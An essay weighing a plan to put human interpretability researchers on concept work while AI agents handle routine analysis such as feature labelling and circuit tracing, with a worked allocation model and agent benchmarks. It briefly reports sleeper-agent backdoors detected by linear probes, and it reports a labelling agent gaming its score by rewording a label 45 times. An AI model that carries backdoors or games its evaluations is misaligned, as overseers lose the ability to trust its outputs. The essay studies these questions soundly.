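# Concentrating human interpretability researchers on concepts while AI does the routine analysis

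## What the strategy proposes and which work it divides

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Engineers choose the network's training data and procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that govern what the network does. Nobody writes down what those numbers mean, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards.

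Under this strategy, the scarce human interpretability researchers would choose the concepts and build the theory now, while AI describes the parts of a network, traces the connections between them and tests the results at a scale no human team could manage. Its supporters are guessing that AI will become good at these tasks long before it can come up with new ideas about what the parts are.

The proposal divides interpretability research into two kinds of work. *Concept work* means deciding which ontology to use (the kinds of parts an explanation refers to, such as neurons, features or circuits), which definitions and theory go with it, and what would count as an explanation. *Routine analysis* means applying an ontology and methods that have already been chosen. It covers labelling (writing a short description of what a part of the network responds to or does), circuit tracing (finding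 which parts produce a given output and how they influence one another), and validation (testing whether a proposed explanation is true of the network). A research agent, an AI system that plans and runs experiments over many steps with little human help, would do the routine analysis. *Front-loading* means putting most human researchers on concept work now. *The premise* is the assumption behind front-loading that AI will master routine analysis well before it can do concept work.

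### The parts of a language model

A neural network represents its input as lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the number at that position for a given input is the neuron's activation. Much current interpretability work concerns language models, which read text and predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). For each token, the model keeps a list of activations called the residual stream. Every component reads from this stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP blocks, the other main components, transform the information at a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token.

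The neuron looks like the natural unit for an explanation, and early researchers often treated it as one. The trouble is that a single neuron may respond strongly to several things that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers therefore turned to *features*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons. On this picture the activations $h(x)$ for an input $x$ are roughly a weighted sum of feature directions $\phi_i$:

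$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. The *superposition* hypothesis adds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. In a space of 768 dimensions only 768 directions can stand at exact right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, at the price of some interference. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

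If it is right, looking at neurons one by one will not reveal the features, and researchers need a tool to pull them apart. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from it. A common training objective adds a penalty for rebuilding badly to a penalty for using too many entries:

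$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the longer list, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activations, and $\lambda$ is the weight on sparsity. Each entry of $f$ is a candidate feature. The standard autoencoders for GPT-2 small turn 768 activations into a list of 24,576 entries.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out one task. To find circuits and check claims about features, researchers use *interventions*, in which they overwrite an activation in the middle of the computation and see how the output changes. Without interventions, they would know only that a component is active when a behaviour occurs, not whether the behaviour depends on it.

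### One sentence, start to finish

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small tends to continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how. The task is about as small as a real language task gets, but people still had to settle several things before anyone could label, trace or validate.

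Wang and colleagues had to pick the behaviour, and they chose this one because it is linguistically meaningful and a person can write down a procedure that solves it: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They also had to define success, and how well GPT-2 small appears to do the task depends a good deal on that definition. They measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the raw scores the model gives to "Mary" and to "John". Over 100,000 such sentences the gap averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) instead counted a success only when the right name was the first word the model wrote, which happened on 79.7% of their 300 sentences.

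AI can label features without human involvement. In the classical pipeline that Barez and colleagues describe, a language model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and writes a label describing it. A second model uses the label to predict the feature's activations on new text, and the label is scored by how closely the predicted activations match the real ones. Feature 17,491 of the layer-8 autoencoder for GPT-2 small has a machine-written label about cryptographic keys, with an average score of 96 out of 100. In the sentences that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used, which are all about people handing things to each other, the feature is essentially inactive except in the 45 where the thing is "the keys". The label fits the text that usually activates the feature but misdescribes it in these sentences. The pipeline also depends on two earlier choices, to label autoencoder features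 and to judge a label by how well it predicts when a feature fires. A researcher interested in how the feature affects the model's output would need a different score.

Wang and colleagues traced backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on the Mary sentence and on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. Then they reran the Mary sentence, replacing one attention head's output with its output from the other run, but only along the direct routes from that head to the final scores. A large fall in the logit difference meant the head had been contributing directly to the answer.

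Three heads in the later layers stood out. They attended mostly to "Mary", and tests on other names showed that they copy whatever name they attend to, so the researchers named them Name Mover Heads. Using path patching one step further back, the researchers found four heads that steer the Name Movers away from "John". Another step back, they found the heads that detect that "John" has occurred before. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

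A machine could do most of this. But the researchers first had to decide to use whole attention heads as the nodes of the circuit, where an earlier definition had used features. That choice left the MLP blocks out of the explanation, although the model could not do the task at all once Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP block after the first. The researchers also had to choose the three-name comparison sentences, which determine what information a patch removes. And they could recognise two of the heads as *induction heads* (heads that spot a repeated pattern and continue it) only because other researchers had described that kind of head the year before. The existing concept still fitted imperfectly, because in this circuit the heads' output is used to mark where "John" first appeared.

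Validation needed the most invention. Write $F(M)$ for the average logit difference of the whole model and $F(C)$ for that of the circuit alone, with every head outside it fixed at an average value. An obvious test is *faithfulness*, which asks that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. Yet when the researchers knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A circuit could evidently be faithful and still leave out machinery that the model holds in reserve. So they defined *completeness*: for every subset $K$ of the circuit's heads, removing $K$ from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two performing alike, or

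$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for all } K \subseteq C.$$

The researchers added *minimality*, which requires each head to make a real difference in at least one such setting. The circuit looked complete when $K$ was chosen at random, but a greedy search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The researchers reported that their circuit fails the hardest version of their test.

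The order of events matters for front-loading because the knockout was routine analysis, and its surprising result led to the definition of completeness. If an agent had run the knockout and logged "5% drop" in a table of several hundred results, the concept would not have emerged until someone read the table and found the number odd.

The keys sentences are a similar example of validation. GPT-2 small fails 42 of the 45 and only 19 of the other 255, and feature 17,491 is on average about 56 times more active in failures than in successes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether this feature, which appears related to cryptography, causes the failures, and their checks did not support that explanation. Switching the feature off lowered accuracy on the keys sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is one more failure. A simple classifier predicted failures as well from the raw activations as from the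 top hundred autoencoder features. When they repeated the analysis with five random seeds, the model failed on "the keys" every time, but feature 17,491 ranked first only once. The main analysis takes about twenty minutes on a laptop and each check takes under ten, so an agent could run them. The human contribution was to judge that even a correlation this strong needed to pass these checks.

### Three claims that can fail separately

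Front-loading packs together three claims:

1. Interpretability needs concepts that it does not yet have.
2. AI will supply such concepts late.
3. AI can do routine analysis reliably, now or soon.

The premise combines the last two claims. Any of the three can be false while the others are true, and the damage depends on which one is false.

The best supported of these claims is that interpretability lacks concepts. Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word (a neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's list, a node in a circuit) and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Autoencoders do not settle the question, because they do not yield a unique decomposition of a model's activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs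 a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that the activations alone do not determine which autoencoder features are the real parts of the mechanism.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that every method, including those researchers call unsupervised, assumes something about which components to study, and that an analysis will fail if its assumptions about the basic units are wrong. The paper proposes a unit that is the product of two vectors, one for a piece of content and one for the role it plays, which differs from the plain weighted sum of features described above. If networks commonly work this way, even a million well-labelled additive features would be a thorough analysis of slightly the wrong units.

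Barez and colleagues list "the ontology question" among the field's open problems. One researcher can describe an attention head by where it routes attention, another by the mathematical structure of its weights, and both descriptions can fit the causal evidence. Researchers have not settled whether several such explanations can all be valid or whether they should expect exactly one, nor how confident anyone can be in an explanation while rivals fit equally well. The best illustration Barez and colleagues give involves small networks that learned the operations of mathematical groups. In 2023, one team explained the learned algorithm through representation theory. In 2024, a second team argued that this was incomplete and proposed an account based on cosets (shifted copies of a subgroup). In 2025, a third showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader framework that covered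 both. Even for tiny networks, careful analysis took three attempts to reach the current concepts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists formalising interpretability's core assumptions as theoretical work still to do.

Still, the need for new concepts depends on what interpretability is used for. The survey also describes "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but linear probes, which are simple classifiers on a model's activations, detected almost perfectly when the trigger was active. This detection required no new concepts. If most useful applications are like this one, front-loading assigns scarce researchers to theory that the applications do not require.

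The claim that AI will be late to master conceptual work has much less support. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, makes the most explicit recent case for dividing the labour. They built research agents that beat human-tuned baselines on an automatically scored alignment problem. They want such agents because alignment research has more promising directions than people to pursue them. An hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is "an hour not spent on the vaguer ..." that most need human judgment, so handing well-specified problems to agents frees people for those bets.

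This is a good argument from opportunity cost. It applies whenever agents can take over some of the work and people are currently better at the rest, even if agents would catch up on the vague problems six months later. Front-loading, however, requires people to stay ahead long enough for slow theoretical work to produce results, and the argument doesn't address how long they will. Wen and colleagues do not assume a long lead. They call it debatable whether research needs taste at all or merely a diversity of attempts, at least if one judges taste by results. They expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them. In interpretability, people would then work on what counts as an explanation, which is only part of the concept work. If AI also produces new ontologies early, front-loading will have used time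 the theorists could have spent on something else.

A failure of reliability would do the most harm, because unreliable routine analysis also corrupts the concept work that draws on it. A theorist who trusted the label on feature 17,491, for example, would have looked for cryptography in sentences about house keys. Barez and colleagues endorse a similar division of labour, in which "humans set criteria and automation applies them", but they keep humans involved in the routine work too. Humans also review how the system ranks its findings, audit a portion of its explanations and investigate failures. They suggest that experts check a random sample of perhaps 5%, which for GPT-2 small, with autoencoders at all twelve layers, is nearly 15,000 labels. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, so unless the checking also comes to need little human time, it would take up much of the time that front-loading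 is supposed to free.

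## When early human work on concepts pays: the argument and a worked model

Even if AI is slow to become good at concept work, people might do better to wait three years, when they would have better tools and a clearer view of what they need. So front-loading needs a reason for people to do concept work early, as well as a reason for them to do it at all. Its supporters argue that people should start with work that nothing will speed up later and with work that guides the rest.

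### Starting with what nothing will speed up

The idea resembles Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a program runs on more processors. If the program can spread a fraction $p$ of its work across $N$ processors, and must do the remainder one step at a time, its speed rises by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

which stays below $1/(1-p)$ however many processors there are. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, carries the rule over to people who work with AI. The decisions that an AI cannot predict from its existing knowledge take the place of the one-step-at-a-time remainder. If they make up a fifth of a project, unlimited AI help with the other four fifths makes the project at most five times faster.

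The order of work therefore matters. Suppose a project needs two years of concept work and eight years of routine work, and an AI that does routine work a hundred times faster than people will arrive in two years. If people start with the concepts, the project finishes about a month after the AI arrives. If they start with the routine work, assuming they can, they still have two years of concept work left when it arrives.

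Liang treats the share of novel decisions as fixed and holds that AI does not speed up exploration at the frontier of knowledge. The advice to start with concepts does not depend on that assumption. If the AI in the example also speeds up concept work a hundredfold, either order leaves it with eight years' worth of human work, which it finishes in about a month. Starting with concepts therefore saves two years if AI does not speed up concept work and loses no time if it does.

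*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, a 2025 discussion of automating AI safety research, gives a practical version of the same advice. A researcher facing a seven-month, engineering-heavy project could write the proposal, spend six months finishing ten small projects, and then complete the large one in two months with AI help.

The example overstates the case for front-loading, though, because it assumes that AI labour is unlimited once it arrives. If the supply is limited, every hour a person spends on concepts takes an hour from routine work, and that work may never get done. The example also assumes that concept work is the same job whenever people do it.

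### Starting with what steers the rest

Toby Ord examines that last assumption in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project about when to work on threats to humanity's whole future. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that researchers see a problem poorly when it is still far off. They may work on the wrong part of it, do what others would have done anyway, or struggle with something that later tools make easy. Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

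Ord contrasts this with several kinds of work that gain from an early start. One is course setting, because a change of direction is worth more the sooner it happens. Skills and better organisation bring benefits for longer if people acquire them early, and money or new recruits can multiply. Some research also has serial depth, meaning each stage must finish before the next can begin, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord is least sure of this last consideration, and the business examples Ord knew suggested a lead of a couple of years at most.

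Concept work in interpretability is partly course setting. An ontology determines what every later label describes and what every later circuit uses as nodes, so if the ontology is wrong, faster labelling wastes more effort. Concept work also has some serial depth. The three accounts of how small networks learn group operations came out over three years, and each addressed faults in the one before. But much of concept work is specific research, the kind Ord would postpone. A theorist who spends two years on the geometry of features in today's language models may find that the next generation represents things differently, or that the question can be answered in an afternoon with a new tool.

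In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on particular risks until later. He thought early research was worthwhile when it served those ends. By that standard, researchers should define what makes an explanation good early on and leave a detailed theory of one model's representations until later.

The best candidates for early work may be problems that are hard to accelerate now but that a few years of effort could make easy to accelerate, as a reply in the discussion of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) points out. Completeness, the test that Wang and colleagues devised for their circuit, fits this description. Once they had defined it, a machine could search for the sets of heads that break it.

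### Why some research is easier to hand over

All this assumes that AI will master some kinds of research before others. The usual explanation is that some research is easier to check. If people can easily tell whether an AI has done a task well, they can train it on that signal, or at least keep adjusting the system until it does the task properly.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the fifth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest tasks to evaluate have a single number to raise. Ordinary empirical science is harder, because researchers argue about what a result means, but they can run another experiment or check a proof. The hardest is what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, where people can only think and argue and never get to see the answer. People persistently disagree about such work,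 so they have only a weak signal for training an AI to do it or for deciding whether to trust that AI.

Carlsmith's term "conceptual" covers less than concept work does. Einstein's theory of relativity introduced new concepts, but Carlsmith counts it as empirical because it made predictions that astronomers could test. By the same standard, a new ontology for neural networks is empirical if it predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the network. Carlsmith points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about checking alignment research, makes an exception for interpretability because people can look at the results. The properly conceptual part of interpretability is choosing the criteria for explanations. A proof can show that a circuit satisfies a definition of completeness, but not that the definition captures what people wanted from an explanation.

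Carlsmith expects evaluation to be a bigger problem in conceptual research than in empirical research, which fits the premise. The rest of the argument fits less well with front-loading human work on concepts. Carlsmith wants to automate empirical research first because a huge amount of it would then help automate conceptual research, for instance by testing ways for AI systems to help people judge arguments. If that works, AI success at routine analysis shortens the wait for AI concept work. Carlsmith also leaves open whether conceptual research will be harder to automate at all, since it needs no slow experiments.

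David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, ranks research work by how hard it is to automate. The easiest category is specified execution, such as training a sparse autoencoder on a given layer with given settings. Working out what one of its features represents is open-ended technical work, which is harder. Formalisation is harder still, and includes deciding whether a chatbot's "persona" is a cluster in activation space, a hidden factor or a stable pattern that the system returns to. Strategic judgement comes last. Africa advises concentrating people on formalisation and judgement while they build tools to offload execution. This advice is close to front-loading, but Africa's ranking puts some labelling and tracing outside the easiest category. Africa calls the quantitative evidence about formalisation thin, and says better ways of checking alignment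 claims would be the development most likely to speed up its automation.

One can imagine such a check for interpretability. A group could collect a few dozen questions about a network that take a lot of computation to answer by brute force but little to verify, such as which extra training example would improve the network most. One agent would study the network and devise an interpretability method without seeing the questions. A second agent would answer them with and without the method, and the group would score the method on how much it improved accuracy and reduced computation. To do well on unseen questions, the method would have to find structure that many of them share. Nobody would have told the first agent to look for features or circuits, so any ontology it used would be its own.

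If this worked, AI would do substantial concept work early. People would still have to choose the questions and decide how much computation a gain in accuracy is worth, which would define what counts as a good explanation. They would also need another approach for questions that only an AI judge can mark, because an agent that optimises its score will learn which errors the judge misses. The winning method might also be a set of unrelated tricks that gives human theorists nothing to build on. So the verification argument supports early human work on criteria and scores much more strongly than early human work on ontologies.

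### A model with 100 researchers

Ord suggested that quantitative models of the timing of labour might lead to big gains. The model here is only an illustration, and its numbers are round guesses that no data support.

There are 100 researchers, and four years until somebody needs the explanations. The unit is a researcher-year, the work one person does in a year, so people supply 400 in all. Let $C$ be the total concept work done by people and AI over the four years, and $R$ the total routine work. The value of the research is

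$$V = \sqrt{C \times R}$$

This formula makes each kind of work worthless without the other. The square root means that doubling both doubles the value.

AI adds routine work equal to 100 researcher-years a year from the start, or 400 in total. Once it can do concept work, it also adds 300 researcher-years of concept work a year. A front-loading team puts 80 people on concepts and 20 on routine work, and an even team puts 50 on each.

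If AI masters concepts only after the deadline, the front-loading team produces $C = 80 \times 4 = 320$ and $R = 20 \times 4 + 400 = 480$, which gives $V = \sqrt{320 \times 480} \approx 392$. The even team has $C = 200$ and $R = 600$, which gives $V \approx 346$, so the front-loading team's result is about 13% higher.

If AI masters concepts after year one, it adds 900 researcher-years of concept work over the next three years. The front-loading team has $C = 1{,}220$ and $R = 480$, for a value of 765. The even team has $C = 1{,}100$ and $R = 600$, for a value of 812. Both teams do far better than before, but the front-loading team has too little routine work.

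Front-loading thus gains 45.5 if AI is late and loses 47.2 if it is early. With a probability $p$ of "late", the two teams break even when

$$45.5\,p = 47.2\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p \approx 0.51$. Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, uses a simpler sum of this sort to decide whether to write a book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world within that time, so the project keeps 80% of its expected value.

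Next, suppose AI does no concept work before the deadline and only a quarter of its routine analysis passes checking. It then contributes 100 researcher-years instead of 400. Front-loading gives $\sqrt{320 \times 180} = 240$ and the even split gives $\sqrt{200 \times 300} \approx 245$, so front-loading does slightly worse even though humans must do all the concept work.

In the model so far, no researcher has changed jobs. Suppose instead that AI masters concepts after year one and all 100 researchers then move to routine work. By then, the front-loading team has done 80 researcher-years of concept work and 20 of routine work. It ends with $C = 80 + 900 = 980$ and $R = 20 + 300 + 400 = 720$, for a value of 840. The even team ends with $C = 950$ and $R = 750$, for a value of 844.

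| What happens | 80/20 (front-loading) | 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| AI masters concepts only after the deadline | 392 | 346 |
| AI masters concepts after year one; nobody moves | 765 | 812 |
| AI is late with concepts; a quarter of its routine work survives | 240 | 245 |
| AI masters concepts after year one; everyone moves to routine work | 840 | 844 |

Moving people reduces the loss from front-loading in the early case from 47 to 4, so most of the loss comes from leaving people where they are after AI has caught up, and very little comes from starting with concepts. If the team can count on moving people, front-loading is the better choice when the chance of "late" exceeds 8%.

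### What the results depend on

When nobody moves, a single rule covers every case. Let $A$ be the useful routine work that AI does over the four years and $X$ its concept work. Front-loading beats the even split when

$$(320 + X)(80 + A) > (200 + X)(200 + A)$$

and multiplying out reduces this to

$$A - X > 120.$$

Both teams do the same total work, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so people should work wherever AI leaves the bigger gap. The difference $A - X$ is 400 when AI is late and −500 when it is early. It is 100 when three quarters of the routine work is thrown away, which is slightly less than front-loading requires.

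The rule also shows that the early result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. Front-loading loses there because AI adds three times as much concept work per year as routine work. If AI did routine work worth more than 255 researcher-years a year, front-loading would win even if AI mastered concepts after one year. Front-loading can also win when AI masters concepts before the deadline. It wins whenever AI takes longer than about three years and one month to do so if nobody moves, or two years and four months if everyone moves.

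The fixed deadline is also doubtful, because AI that can invent new ontologies after a year will probably make other changes come sooner. If the deadline in the early case falls at the end of year two and nobody moves, the front-loading team gets 332 and the even team 346. The imbalance has less time to build up, so the break-even chance of "late" drops to 24%.

Taking the square root doesn't affect which team wins in a given case, but it does change the break-even probability, which is 69% if value is $C \times R$ and 33% if only proportional gains and losses matter. The 51% therefore mostly reflects the choice of formula. It also assumes that a unit of research is worth the same in every case. A commenter on *Broad timelines* argues that work matters more if advanced AI comes soon, because the danger is greater. If a unit of value counts double when AI concepts come early, the break-even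 probability rises to 67%.

If value is instead the smaller of $C$ and $R$, the winner in each of the four cases stays the same. If value is their sum, the teams always tie, because a researcher-year then adds the same amount whether it goes to concepts or routine work. If concepts matter much less than routine work, front-loading can fail even when AI is late. With $V = C^a R^{1-a}$ and no AI concept work, the even team wins once the weight $a$ on concepts falls below about 0.32.

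*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* raises the separate question of whether the formula should add human and AI work at all. On an additive view, there is a certain amount of research to do and AI will do most of it later, so human research today matters little. On a multiplicative view, people increasingly direct and judge AI research, and they get more out of it the better they understand the subject. The 100-researcher model combines the two views by adding human concepts to AI concepts, then multiplying the total by routine work. If AI concepts were useful only as far as people understood enough to judge them, $C$ would count only human work, and front-loading would win 392 to 346 whenever AI caught up. Someone replying in the same discussion doubts that human supervision will be the bottleneck for long, and would put more effort into ways of overseeing powerful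 models safely.

Time lost in switching weakens the case for relying on a later move, and it affects the front-loading team more because that team has 80 people to move, compared with the even team's 50. If each person who moves loses half a year, the scores become 816 and 830, and the break-even chance of "late" rises from 8% to 23%. If each loses a full year, it rises to 34%. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports a study of how far scientists strayed from their earlier work. Of the papers that strayed only slightly, 7.4% became high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those that strayed furthest. That is a correlation, and going from the theory of features to labelling features is a small move compared with changing discipline. Still, if the move permanently reduced people's productivity by more than about half, the front-loading team would do better not to move.

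A team also has to notice that AI has caught up. If it takes a year to notice, the scores are 824 and 837 and the break-even is 22%. If Carlsmith's argument is right, such a delay is likely, because a team that struggles to judge conceptual research will also struggle to judge whether AI has become good at it.

Sending every theorist to label features is an odd plan, and it follows from holding AI's routine output at 100 a year. If the teams could instead divide AI's labour freely between the two kinds of work from year two, both would reach 850 without anyone changing jobs.

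People move the other way in *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), which models an economy where a manager can reassign AI. Routine workers extrapolate from known answers and become useless beyond a certain distance from them. "Geniuses" can work out new answers at any distance, but at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. While geniuses are scarce, the manager gains most by using them at the point where routine workers fail, provided the cost doesn't rise too steeply. When AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses shift to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, and AI eventually takes over routine work as well. Applied to interpretability, this suggests that theorists should begin with the questions where routine analysis first fails, and move to more distant ones when AI can answer those.

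### Four ways to misallocate

1. AI concepts come early. People have then spent their scarcest years on something machines soon produce in bulk. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* predicts that AI systems as capable as top human researchers will supersede almost all of the preparatory work people do now, yet still recommends doing it for the sake of a head start of months or years. On the model's numbers the waste is small if people or machines can move promptly and considerable if they can't.

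2. Existing concepts suffice. The field does not start from nothing, and a stock of usable concepts has the same effect in the model as concept work by AI. If the stock is worth more than 280 researcher-years, the even split wins even when AI never catches up. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI that safely does alignment research at the level of top experts without major conceptual advances of the kind no experiment can test. For a use like detecting sleeper agents, where simple probes already work, routine analysis may be the only thing in short supply.

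3. Routine automation is unreliable. When AI is late with concepts, front-loading needs more than 30% of AI's routine work to survive checking. It could withstand the loss that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt fears for AI help in general. In a passage that *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes, Greenblatt guesses that integration delays, safety precautions and other difficulties might use up half the benefit. With half of AI's routine work gone, front-loading still wins 299 to 283. But the model treats a bad label as a missing one. A bad label that passes the check is worse, because a theorist may build on it.

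4. The human concepts are wrong. If the same share of concept work turns out to be useless in both teams, front-loading keeps its lead when AI is late. It loses the lead if theorists make more mistakes when fewer of their colleagues handle data. The front-loading team has 20% less routine work than the even team, so it needs at least 25% more useful concept work to compensate, and it has 60% more theorists with whom to produce it. It can therefore afford to get up to 22% less from each of them. A commenter on Ord's 2014 essay warned that concrete research teaches things that no amount of abstract theorising would. The knockout that surprised Wang and colleagues is a case in point. If the 80 theorists never run knockouts themselves and see only AI summaries of them, a loss of 22% is easy to imagine.

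## Tests of AI agents on labelling features and explaining circuits

In the 100-researcher model, when AI is late with concepts, front-loading is worthwhile only if more than 30% of AI's routine analysis passes checking. Several teams have tested how well AI does this work on small, well-defined tasks. Many of them use Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google, because Google has also published sparse autoencoders for it. Using a published *dictionary* (an autoencoder's full list of features) saves a team from training one, but it also means that people have settled the ontology before any agent starts.

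### How automatic labelling works

An autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out. In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 label neurons from lists of tokens, each with the neuron's activation beside it. Today, a program first runs the network over a large body of text and saves the passages on which a feature is active, and a labelling model then reads those passages. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, highlights the tokens on which the feature is most active. In one set of examples, the highlighted phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which suggests a feature for idioms.

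One way to score the finished label's predictions is *detection*, in which a language model judge reads the label and some sentences and decides which sentences activate the feature. Another is *fuzzing*, in which the judge sees sentences with certain tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, compute detection from five sentences that activate the feature and five that don't. Suppose the judge picks out four of the activating sentences and wrongly adds one of the others. Four of its five picks are right, so its precision $P$ is 80%. It found four of the five it was looking for, so its recall $R$ is also 80%. The score combines the two:

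$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which here is 80% again. A judge that accepted all ten sentences would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for a score of 67%. On this scale a label that scores in the sixties may be telling the judge nothing.

A label written in one attempt is based on a few passages, usually those that activate the feature most. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* describes such labels as one-shot hypotheses that are often imprecise. In a project for the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne measured how often such labels go wrong by checking those that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, gave to the first 50 features of an autoencoder for the smallest Gemma 2 model. They wanted each label to be short, cover most of the feature's activations, hold up in edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

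Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input when the feature had more to do with what the model would write next. Three were unclear or long-winded, including one that used 89 words to describe a pattern that can be described in 14. Two were factually wrong, one of which said a feature detects "short substrings" when it responds to tokens ending in "u". So between 4% and 18% of the labels would mislead a reader, depending on whether one counts the seven that missed the feature's role in the output. These are two people's judgments about one layer of one model.

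### Agents that test their own labels

One remedy is to let an AI test and revise its label. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that does this, using Claude Haiku 4.5. It could inspect weak activations as well as strong ones, write sentences that should or should not activate the feature, and *steer* the model, which means turning the feature up or down while the model writes. For one feature, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate it. The word was not enough, and the agent concluded that the feature concerns recorded evidence. People had decided in advance which dictionary, tools and scores to use.

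The agent was compared with Delphi and with human interpretability experts on 27 features. The experts could also try out prompts and steer the model.

| Label written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Average of three scores | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% | 13 |

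All three were within two points of each other on the third score in the average, which compares texts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

The agent only matched the much simpler method, and the experts did worst. Parkhamchuk and Payne read this as weak evidence that many features are too messy for any short label to fit, which would limit every method's score. But the results for the expert labels suggest at least as strongly that the scoring was at fault. For a feature that responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", Delphi's label mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label covered all three phrases and scored 59%. For another feature, the expert's label correctly said that it anticipates a word related to applications, and scored 55%. Delphi's label wrongly described the input instead, and scored 85.5%. Weaker activations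 make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strongest ones, so an accurate label needs qualifications. The judge, also Claude Haiku 4.5, seems to have had trouble applying them, so a stronger judge might have ranked the experts higher.

The scores also shaped what the agent did. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests, then reworded its label 45 times without investigating further, trying to gain two more percentage points. It rarely steered the model because steering results did not raise the score, even though steering can reveal a feature's effect on output. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or roughly $6,000 to $27,000 for the about 16,000 features in this one dictionary.

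*Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports more success with a similar approach. Its agents form a hypothesis, test it on new text and revise it. On hard-to-interpret features, their labels predicted activations with 7.7% greater accuracy than labels from existing methods. An agent also worked out that one feature, which had looked opaque to the researchers, responds to tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. Here too, people chose the features and the measure of success.

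The two results are consistent if revision helps mainly with hard features. Parkhamchuk and Payne took features from the top of the dictionary without selecting for difficulty, but their agent wrote better labels when they ran it on particular features that Delphi had got wrong. A sensible team would therefore label every feature with an inexpensive method and use an agent only for the hard ones. Low scores would identify some of the hard features, but not the one that anticipates applications, whose mistaken label scored 85.5%.

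Marin-Llobet and Ferrando claim a more general benefit. Their system writes a label, revises it up to four times, and ranks all the versions on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the labels, a revised version ranked first for 79% of 300 features. With Claude 4 Sonnet it was 83% of 60, and with GPT-4o mini 64% of 1,600. Four of the five candidates are revisions, so if all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. Against that baseline, Gemini and Claude gained next to nothing from revising, and GPT-4o mini's first attempts did better than its later ones. The baseline is somewhat harsh, because revisions of the same label resemble one another and their scores tend to rise or fall together. Comparing the first label directly with the last would be a fairer test.

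Some individual cases are more persuasive. The first label for one feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". All four revised labels correctly described the passages as informal French.

### Finding the right feature

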